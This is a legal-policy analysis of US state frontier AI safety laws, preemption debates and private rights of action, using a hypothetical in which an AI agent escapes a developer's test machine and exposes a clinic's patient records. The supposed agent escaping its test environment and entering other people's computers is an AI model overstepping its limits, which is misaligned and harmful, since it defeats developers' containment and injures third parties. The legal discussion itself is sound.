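New York and Illinois have adopted the same template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", as the firm explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought the act into line with California's law. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New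 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The governor of Illinois signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, and many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The table's details for New York come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and those for Illinois come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill as the state senate passed it.

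| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Filing before a large developer may operate | None | From 2027, renewed every two years | From 2027, renewed every year |

New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write regulations, including ones that add reporting and publication duties. Without new legislation, the office could require developers to report how they isolate their tests, but it is much less clear whether it could require them to isolate anything.

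All three states can make federal guidance binding on a developer that opts in. State officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting serious incidents are at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then declare that it will follow that document instead. After that, failing to meet the document's standards violates state law, even if the document uses only "should".

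California and New York use this mechanism only for incident reporting, so it could not make the advice on isolation binding there. The Illinois version covers the whole Act, but the federal document must also require independent audits. A document that does so is hardly guidance, so in practice Illinois may need to wait for a federal statute.

### Safe harbours

Texas gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with NIST's AI framework or another recognised one and found the violation through their own internal review. The defence applies only to violations of the state's own 2025 AI statute, which the attorney general alone enforces, so it would not affect the clinic's negligence claim.

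Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies using AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring, to run a risk-management programme in line with NIST's framework or a similar standard. Companies could then have cited their compliance as a defence if the attorney general sued. These duties never took effect. xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the Act in court, and according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled. The replacement is based on giving people notice.

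Ohio has had a broader defence since 2018, though it isn't specific to AI. A business can defeat a negligence claim over a data breach by showing that its security programme reasonably conforms to a listed standard, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. When the standard changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version. An Ohio clinic could use this defence if its own patients sued it over a breach.

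Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect AI developers from product liability claims. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with "industry best practices" and give the attorney general a data sheet on, for example, foreseeable risks and red-teaming results. If the whole industry isolates its tests badly, the "industry best practices" standard could still protect every developer.

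Such a law can also protect a developer for having good written procedures even if its safeguards fail in practice. The developer in the clinic example might have had excellent procedures and still misconfigured the machine from which the agent escaped. A lawmaker could limit the defence to developers that actually isolated the test in question. Another option is a presumption of reasonable care that the claimant can rebut with evidence. The clinic could then still bring its claim, but the claim would be harder to prove.

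SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law give developers no such protection. Each provides that its duties add to those under other laws, so a developer that fully follows its own framework can still lose a negligence case.

### Codes that courts can weigh

British law gives some official codes a defined role in court. Under section 38 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, either side in a civil or criminal case may rely on a breach of the Highway Code to help prove or disprove liability, though a breach does not by itself make anyone liable to prosecution. In Powell v Phillips (1972), a car hit a woman who was walking in the road at night, contrary to the Code's advice. The Court of Appeal still refused to find her partly to blame, because a breach is only one of the circumstances a judge considers.

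Codes approved under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 have more force. If prosecutors prove that an employer did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court must find a breach of the underlying legal duty unless the employer shows that it met that duty in some other way.

The same approach would suit AI testing, because the developer holds the test logs. A developer that left its test machines online would have to prove that its software barriers were as good as disconnecting them. Parliament would first need to create an underlying duty, perhaps to take reasonable steps to stop AI agents from entering other people's computers. It would also have to extend the rule to civil cases, because the 1974 Act shifts the burden of proof only in criminal ones.

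Codes are fairly easy to revise. The government must consult on changes to the Highway Code and put them before Parliament, where either House has 40 days to block them. The greater danger is that nobody will revise them. An old code can protect a careless company, much as the 1972 noise code helped the knitwear employers in Baker v Quantum Clothing.

### Adopting a published standard

A legislature can also make a document binding by naming it in a statute, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. This saves writing technical rules but keeps the document's weaknesses, including vague verbs such as "consider". The statute would have to say that every recommendation in a particular chapter is mandatory, or rewrite the important ones.

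The drafter must also choose whether the law refers to a fixed edition of the guidance or to the latest one. With a fixed edition, everyone knows what the law requires, but the edition goes out of date. The US rule on flammable liquids in workplaces still draws on a fire-safety standard from 1969. US federal agencies have little choice, because the rules on incorporating outside documents into regulations limit them to the edition they name.

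A law that requires people to follow the latest edition of a guidance document stays current, but it lets whoever writes the guidance change people's legal duties. Pennsylvania once required doctors to assess injured workers under the "most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association. In Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board (2017), the state's Supreme Court struck down this requirement because legislators had let a private body decide what the law would be. The legislature responded by naming the sixth edition in the statute.

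A state that adopted future editions of NIST guidance would face a similar legal risk. It would also face a political risk, because a new administration could have NIST delete the advice on isolation, which would end the duty under state law. Texas's approach is probably safer, because it refers to the most recent version of NIST's document only in a defence that companies can choose not to use. For a duty, the best compromise may be to let a state agency approve each new edition after a short consultation.

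### Agency rules, licences and contracts

An agency rule can be far more specific than a statute. It could require developers to block all outgoing connections, run an automated check within an hour of each test, and keep the logs for two years. A developer who skipped the check would break the rule even if no agent escaped, so officials could act before anyone was harmed.

The main drawback of a binding rule is the time it takes to issue. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that federal workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average. At that pace, an agency that began writing a rule when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 would issue it in 2030. Few agencies have the power to write such a rule for AI developers.

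Under a licensing law, a developer may not operate until it has permission. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will instead bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in either state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered.

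A true licence would require an official to judge whether the developer's isolation was good enough. That is the strongest control available but also the easiest to misuse, because a regulator can delay a company it dislikes or approve one it depends on without proper scrutiny.

A public body can write the guidance into its purchasing contracts without new legislation. This binds only suppliers that want the business. The clause should cover all of a supplier's tests, since an agent built for consumers can escape as easily as one built for the government. A federal contract could also, in principle, release a developer from a state duty, because SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

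### European standards and general validity

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already places a binding duty on providers, and a harmonised standard would set out how to meet it. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the duty. Following the Code of Practice does not create that presumption.

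Standards are slow to produce, and the standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for the rules on high-risk AI systems. Standards can also have less effect in private disputes than claimants might hope. In James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt (2016), a builder blamed cracks in a Dublin youth centre on defective crushed stone. The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it, but that the standard did not determine how an Irish judge should decide a contract claim.

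The Commission could instead adopt an implementing act, a measure that applies existing legislation, to give the Code of Practice "general validity" across the Union. The AI Act does not define that phrase, but the EU's data protection regulation uses it for codes that companies can choose not to join. The implementing act would therefore probably not force Meta to follow the Code, which it refused to sign.

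Some developers would also fight it. According to the think-tank report *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, the Code requires outside evaluation of models unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators. The Act itself has no such requirement, and industry objected that the Code went too far. An implementing act can apply the duties in the Act but cannot add new ones.

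### Who should write the standard

SB 53 lets each developer decide what its framework requires. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends that choice. It argues that developers hold much of the technical expertise, and that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while delay leaves the public exposed. It recommends that developers design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, that public bodies check their claims, and that lawmakers use the evidence to write better laws. One of the report's thirteen writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though this does not refute the argument.

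State AI safety laws are weak on checking whether companies comply. SB 53 gives California officials summaries, incident reports and tips from whistleblowers, but it creates no inspectors and no power to test a model. CSIS reports that legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to the bill in July 2025 and removed it before passage. New York's bill lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. CSIS concludes that most of the laws that passed were modest and mirrored what companies already did.

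Illinois kept its audit, but the auditor mainly checks whether a developer has a framework covering the listed subjects and follows it. A developer that promises isolation "where appropriate" in its framework could therefore pass the audit every year.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, separates the question of whether a developer follows its framework from the question of whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private firms could eventually help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but only the government would decide whether the frameworks are good enough. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and revise them on a fixed cycle. Developers would contribute evidence but would not write the standards,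 and following the standards would not make them immune from lawsuits.

This plan depends on the government hiring people who understand the models as well as the developers do. A mistaken standard would affect the whole industry at once, and the blueprint makes such mistakes harder to undo because it bars any revision that would leave the public less protected. Some developers might also not disclose better safeguards, because demonstrating one can lead the regulator to require it of everyone.

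ARI has the better argument on isolation. An outsider can check whether a test machine can reach the internet, so a regulator could require isolation as a minimum now without stopping anyone from doing more. Carnegie's case is stronger where experts still disagree, such as on how high a model can score on a hacking test before it is too dangerous to release.

### Preemption by federal law

Congress could override, or "preempt," most of the state laws described here. Valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. The President cannot preempt state law by executive order alone.

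So far, the administration has mostly used measures that lack this force. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of a federal broadband fund. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

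In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that a law like Colorado's original AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's account suggests that neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling by the end of November. Lawsuits can still put pressure on a state, and Colorado rewrote its law while two were pending.

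A federal statute would be a much greater threat to state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but would still have let them regulate its use. In return, large developers would have had to publish frameworks and hire independent auditors every six months.

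On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On that wording, a state probably could not require developers to publish how they isolate their tests, but it might still be able to require the isolation itself, which is not one of the three listed subjects. Because the bar applies to "new" obligations, it is also arguable that SB 53 would remain in force.

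On 19 November Trahan outlined a different approach called floor preemption, under which stricter state laws would stand and weaker ones would be overridden. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats take control of both houses when the new Congress begins on 3 January. House Republicans hope to pass the summer bill before then, according to a Russian newspaper report, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill that has not become law by that date lapses and must be reintroduced.

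Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies cannot easily follow fifty different ones. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said on 1 December that the costs fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This objection is fair for some state AI laws but weak for the frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and are nearly the same in all three states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

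The Senate also has a draft, from Marsha Blackburn, that would displace state law only where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The proposals would have different effects on ordinary negligence and consumer claims.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would leave of tort and consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 and its task force | In force | All of it, unless a court finds a conflict with existing federal law |
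| White House framework of March 2026 | A request to Congress | All of it until Congress acts |
| Great American AI Act | A discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act | Laws on the use of AI; claims about how a developer tests its models could be at risk |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Pending in the House | Generally applicable law, which should include both |
| Trahan's revision | An outline without full text | Probably the same, plus stricter state AI laws |
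| Blackburn's draft | A draft from March 2026 | Whatever does not conflict with it |

Small differences in wording could decide whether the clinic can still sue. In Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine (2002), the Supreme Court held that a ban on state boating safety "law or regulation" did not stop a widower from suing over an engine without a propeller guard. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), it held that a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices blocked negligence claims. The FRONTIER Act uses the word "obligations", which sounds more like "requirements", so the clinic would have to rely on the bill's clause protecting generally applicable law.

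Even an express clause of that kind may not be enough. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), a driver injured in a car without an airbag sued the manufacturer. The federal statute preserved common-law claims, but the Supreme Court rejected hers 5–4 because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. If federal officials similarly let AI developers choose between disconnecting their test machines and using software barriers, a developer could argue that the clinic may not sue it for choosing one over the other.

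## Deciding whether private persons may enforce the duty

If a legislature requires developers to isolate their test environments and a developer breaks that law, the clinic can still sue for negligence. It can sue under the law itself only if the law contains a private right of action. Courts usually don't infer one when a statute doesn't mention private suits.

### When the statute is silent

American federal courts used to be more willing to infer a right to sue. In Cannon v. University of Chicago (1979), a woman rejected by two medical schools sued under a federal ban on sex discrimination in education. The statute did not mention private lawsuits, but the Supreme Court allowed hers, partly because Congress had written that "no person" should suffer such discrimination.

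Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) made private enforcement much harder. Alabama offered its driving test only in English, and Martha Sandoval argued that this broke federal regulations against practices with a discriminatory effect. The Court held 5–4 that she could not enforce the regulations, because a private person can sue only if Congress intended to create both a private right and a private remedy. A statute that focuses on the party it regulates, rather than on the people it protects, does not suggest that intent. An agency's regulation also cannot create a right to sue that Congress did not create.

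A provision that reads "A developer shall isolate its test environments" would probably fail this test because it focuses on the developer. An agency that turned its advice on isolation into a binding rule could not fix the problem by creating a private claim itself.

State courts decide this question for state statutes, and California's courts are also cautious. In Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino (2010), a card dealer sued under a statute that makes tips the property of the employees who earn them. The California Supreme Court found no clear sign that the legislature meant to let employees sue under it, though the dealer might have a claim under ordinary property law.

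British courts ask whether Parliament imposed the duty to protect a limited class of people and meant to let them sue. In Groves v Lord Wimborne (1898), a boy lost his forearm in an ironworks machine that his employer had failed to fence. The Court of Appeal let him sue because the statute protected factory workers and its maximum fine of £100 was not an adequate remedy. In Cutler v Wandsworth Stadium (1949), a bookmaker could not sue a greyhound track for refusing him the space that a statute required it to provide. The House of Lords thought Parliament had meant to protect the betting public, not bookmakers' incomes. A duty to isolate AI tests protects nearly everyone with a computer, so a court is unlikely to find that it protects a limited class.

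EU law can allow private claims more readily. In Muñoz v Frumar (2002), the Court of Justice held that a fruit trader could sue a competitor for breaking EU rules on how to label grapes, although the rules did not mention private claims. It is unsettled whether that reasoning extends to the AI Act's duties on frontier models.

Even opponents of private suits want legislators to state in the statute whether private persons may sue. In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a Progressive Policy Institute paper, Goldberg and Hansen (2025) argue that AI laws should expressly exclude private claims, because litigating whether a silent statute allows them can take years. They quote the Supreme Court's remark in *Cannon* that the "far better course" is for legislators to specify what they intend.

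### What the drafter has to decide

A statute that creates a private right of action needs to specify who may sue. A right limited to "consumers" would exclude the clinic. A right for "any person injured by a breach" would cover the patients, and also the clinic if the statute defines "person" to include organisations. The statute would have to separately authorise the patients' association to sue before anyone was hurt, and the association would still have to show standing in federal court.

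The drafter can also limit which breaches victims may sue over. It makes sense to let them sue over breaches that can harm outsiders, such as leaving a test machine online, and to have officials handle those that seldom do, such as filing a form late.

Some statutes let people sue without showing harm, while others require harm but set minimum damages. California's *SB 243*, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires an "injury in fact" and lets the victim recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

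For the clinic, the wording on damages matters most. Negligence law may deny it most of its $600,000 because the loss is purely financial. A statute could avoid that problem by allowing damages for "financial loss, including the cost of investigating and notifying patients". Without such words, the developer would argue that the usual rule against recovering purely financial loss still applies.

Whether anyone sues can depend on who pays the legal fees. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so a patient who lost $400 has little reason to hire one unless the statute makes a losing developer pay the patient's legal fees. In England the loser normally pays the winner's fees, but this also deters people with uncertain claims, who could end up paying the developer's.

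California's general privacy statute shows how notice can work. When thieves steal personal data from a careless business, the people affected can claim a fixed sum, originally $100 to $750 each, but must first give the business 30 days to cure the violation. They need not wait if they claim only their actual financial losses. Improving security after a breach does not count as curing it. A similar period would make sense if a developer has left a machine online and no harm has resulted, but it would be useless to a clinic whose records have already leaked.

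Finally, the drafter must say whether a breach can support claims under other laws. If the statute is silent, lawyers may use California's Unfair Competition Law to sue over the breach and avoid limits that legislators negotiated. But a broad bar on such claims could also remove a negligence claim that victims could bring before the statute existed.

### The frontier AI statutes

The laws aimed at the most dangerous models give victims the least legal recourse. California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have let the attorney general seek damages, punitive damages and injunctions. For violations that hurt someone, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations.

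SB 1047 provided that the attorney general "may" sue and did not mention victims, so a court following Lu would probably not have let victims sue under it. Penalties would have gone to a state fund, and the enforcement section did not specify who would receive any damages.

Lawmakers had also cut back enforcement before the veto. Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024) reports that late amendments concentrated it in the attorney general's office and narrowed the scope for acting before harm occurred. Newsom did not base his veto on private suits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, quotes his objection that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis.

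SB 53 dropped the claim for damages. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, ended one message about the new version with "No liability". Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a penalty requires a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General".

SB 53 does give one group of private persons, employees, a claim against a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The court can also issue a temporary order, which stays in force during an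 appeal.

This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The July 2025 draft covered employees generally, as well as contractors. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* found that opponents objected strongly to the early drafts. An engineer who only configures test machines may fall outside the final definition, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. A protected report could reveal facts that the clinic needs, but the clinic cannot bring the employee's claim.

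Neither New York nor Illinois gives victims a claim under its version of the statute. New York's RAISE Act leaves penalties to the attorney general and disclaims any private right of action. Illinois courts sometimes infer such a right, but under Fisher v. Lexington Health Care (1999) a claimant must show, among other things, that a private suit is necessary to provide an adequate remedy. That is hard to argue when the state can impose penalties and the victim can still sue for negligence.

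### Children harmed by companion chatbots

In September 2026 California took a different approach to companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, lets an injured child, or a parent acting for the child, sue the company that operates the chatbot. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), it was the only bill in the state's 2026 AI and privacy package to create a private right of action.

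The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, allows private suits over five kinds of breach:

- failing to have a crisis protocol for suicide and self-harm;

- omitting safeguards such as usage reminders;

- omitting default settings that only a parent can change, including a two-hour daily limit;

- failing to tell children that they are talking to an AI;

- failing to take reasonable measures against specified behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or simulating romantic interest.

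A child cannot sue merely because the operator skipped a risk assessment or an audit. Only public prosecutors can act on those breaches, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence and $15,000 for intentional violations.

The child must have suffered actual harm. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". TCPAWorld (2026), a legal blog, notes that the statute does not define that phrase. Courts could borrow the definition from Molien v. Kaiser (1980), where the California Supreme Court said that distress is serious if a reasonable person could not adequately cope with it.

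A child who wins the suit can recover actual damages and legal fees and get an injunction. The April draft also mentioned punitive damages, as the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) shows, but the final text does not. The committee also discussed a New York bill under which courts would presume that a chatbot caused a child's self-harm if the chatbot had encouraged it. The committee worried that the presumption might look like favouring one side, and California's law does not include it.

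SB 1119 bars private plaintiffs from using the Unfair Competition Law to enforce the bill's duties, but it preserves other remedies, so families can still bring negligence and product liability claims. SB 53 contains no comparable bar. A plaintiff could cite the difference to argue that legislators would have barred such suits in SB 53 if they had wanted to, though a bill passed in 2026 is weak evidence of what legislators intended when they passed SB 53 in 2025.

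Children lost some protection when SB 1119 repealed duties towards known minors, including the duty to remind them every three hours to take a break. Under SB 243, a successful claim for breach of those duties had carried a minimum award of $1,000. The repeal appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, while most of the new duties begin on 1 July.

The clinic could not use SB 1119, but a law on testing could copy its structure. Under such a law, victims could sue over failures that harmed them, and officials would enforce the paperwork requirements.

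### California's retreat on digital wiretapping

Twenty days after signing SB 1119, Newsom signed a bill abolishing another private claim, which arose under a section added in 2015 to California's 1967 wiretapping statute. The section restricts "pen registers", devices that record the numbers a telephone dials without recording the conversation. Lawyers argued that ordinary website tracking software was a pen register. Plaintiffs could claim $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, and did not have to prove any loss.

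Plaintiffs have filed more than 4,700 digital wiretapping suits since 2022, and about two-thirds include a pen-register claim, according to National Law Review (2026), which cites Reuters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690* (2026) describes a solo lawyer who targeted about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento, using another lawyer as the plaintiff in every case, though neither was a customer. That account comes from the bill's sponsor, a coalition that wanted to stop these suits, but the committee agreed that businesses generally settled quickly because the potential liability was so large.

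From 1 January 2027, SB 690 will allow only the attorney general to sue private companies over pen registers on websites and apps. It also applies to pending cases filed in the previous two years, so companies that have not settled will benefit, but those that settled will not get their money back.

The original bill would have exempted almost any commercial use of data from the wiretapping statute. The committee rejected this exemption as too broad, since some of the other claims concern serious intrusions. National Law Review's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 690, Ending the Private Right of Action* (2026) doubts that the narrower law will do much to reduce abusive suits, because plaintiffs can still rely on older sections of the statute.

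### What the clinic's patients could claim

Fixed damages can produce a very large total when many people are affected. If a law on AI testing copied the wiretapping statute's $5,000 figure, the developer in the clinic example would owe 40,000 people $5,000 each, or $200 million, even if nobody misused any of the records.

Suppose that 300 patients each lose $400 and another 100 each lose $6,800 to identity theft. These invented figures show how much the rule matters.

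| Rule for the patients' claims | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 each, without proof of harm | 40,000 × $5,000 | $200 million |
| $1,000 each, without proof of harm | 40,000 × $1,000 | $40 million |
| Fixed damages, capped at $1 million per incident | $25 for each patient | $1 million |
| Actual losses only | (300 × $400) + (100 × $6,800) | $800,000 |
| Actual losses, if above $1,000 | 100 × $6,800 | $680,000 |

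The clinic's own $600,000 would come on top if the statute let organisations sue.

Even a weak claim for $200 million is worth a lot of money. If the patients had a 2% chance of winning, the claim's expected value would be $4 million, and the developer might sensibly pay $3 million to settle it. With the same chance of winning, a claim for $680,000 would be worth $13,600, which would barely cover an expert's report.

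The definition of a violation can increase the total further. If the agent opened each file three times and the law counted every opening, $200 million would become $600 million. Illinois had this problem with its 2008 law on biometric data. White Castle, a restaurant chain, scanned its employees' fingerprints, and the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that each scan was a separate violation. Goldberg and Hansen put the potential liability at $17 billion for 9,500 employees, or nearly $1.8 million each. In 2024 Illinois limited the law to one recovery per person.

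Judges sometimes narrow a claim when the total damages would be enormous. California already lets patients seek $1,000 each, without proving any loss, from a health provider that negligently releases their medical records. Sutter Health faced a $4 billion claim after a thief stole a computer holding about four million patients' records. A state appeal court dismissed the claim in 2014 because nobody alleged that anyone had looked at the records. Under that law, the patients in the clinic example might find it easier to sue the clinic than the developer, but they would have to show that somebody viewed their files.

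### Whether victims should be able to sue

Public enforcers miss cases because they lack staff or interest. Biometric data provides a rare comparison between private and public enforcement. Illinois lets individuals sue, whereas the Texas law of 2009 leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Illinois users sued Facebook over its face-recognition software in 2015 and settled for $650 million, which paid claimants roughly $400 each. Texas did not sue until 2022, after the company had announced it was shutting down the software, and the state then won a $1.4 billion settlement. The private suit came seven years earlier and paid the people affected, while the public suit produced more money, which is a good argument for allowing both.

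Private suits can also uncover facts that regulators lack. In 1999 a West Virginia farmer, Wilbur Tennant, sued the chemical company DuPont over his dying cattle. His lawyer obtained internal documents about a toxic chemical used to make Teflon and sent them to the Environmental Protection Agency. DuPont later paid $16.5 million to settle the agency's case. The clinic could similarly obtain test logs that no official had thought to request. But many settlements keep the evidence secret, so a drafter who values disclosure should stop parties from hiding safety information from regulators.

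Goldberg and Hansen, who work for a law firm that defends companies, argue against private suits. A 2019 ruling held that claimants under the Illinois biometric law need not show harm. They report that cases under the law rose from nine in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after. They also cite a study in which the average payout was $506 per plaintiff and $11.5 million for the lawyers. The filing figures are useful evidence, but the payout comparison is misleading because it sets one person's share against the lawyers' fee for representing the whole class. In a case with 50,000 class members, $506 each would total $25.3 million.

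Opponents of private enforcement also argue that officials are better at distinguishing honest mistakes from misconduct. California's attorney general said in 2021 that 75% of companies that received a notice about privacy violations had then complied. Notices work well when a company is missing a privacy policy, but they do much less for people whose medical records have already leaked.

Goldberg and Hansen mainly object to suits by people who have lost nothing. They accept that injured people should have a remedy, but think existing law already provides one. The clinic is a good counterexample, since the rule on purely financial loss could defeat its negligence claim even if the developer was plainly careless.

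A requirement of actual harm would stop most of the suits that California came to regret, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in a footnote to its SB 690 analysis that it can also significantly weaken the remedy, because harm often occurs long after a privacy violation. A thief might use a patient's details five years after they were stolen, when nobody can tell which breach they came from. A small fixed payment with a cap on the total, as in the third row of the table, would give such patients some compensation without threatening to bankrupt the developer, though $25 each would be little more than symbolic.

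Private enforcement can also produce inconsistent rulings. One jury might accept software barriers as adequate isolation while another requires disconnected machines, and a developer could wait years for an appeal court to settle the question. In the wiretapping suits, judges applying a telephone statute to websites have reached badly inconsistent results. A precise duty would prevent much of this inconsistency, since a ban on connecting test machines to the internet leaves less to argue about than a duty of "reasonable" isolation.

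The effect on disclosure is harder to judge. If anyone could sue over any sentence in a safety framework, developers would have a reason to write vaguer frameworks. Yet Zhu found that developers weakened their frameworks even without that threat, so protecting them from lawsuits would not guarantee candour. American aviation law offers a partial solution. Nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a damages claim, but victims can still sue and prove the facts in other ways. An AI law could similarly bar the use of a developer's incident report as evidence in damages claims, while requiring the developer to preserve its test logs and give them to a victim who sues.

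A drafter could combine these ideas in two sentences for a duty to isolate tests: "A person, including an organisation, that suffers a financial loss above $1,000 because a developer breached this section may recover the whole loss and reasonable legal fees. Only the attorney general may sue over a breach that caused no loss." The clinic could recover its $600,000 if it proved the breach and its losses. The 100 patients with large losses could also sue, but the 300 who lost $400 each could not. Most of the 40,000 would have to rely on the attorney general.
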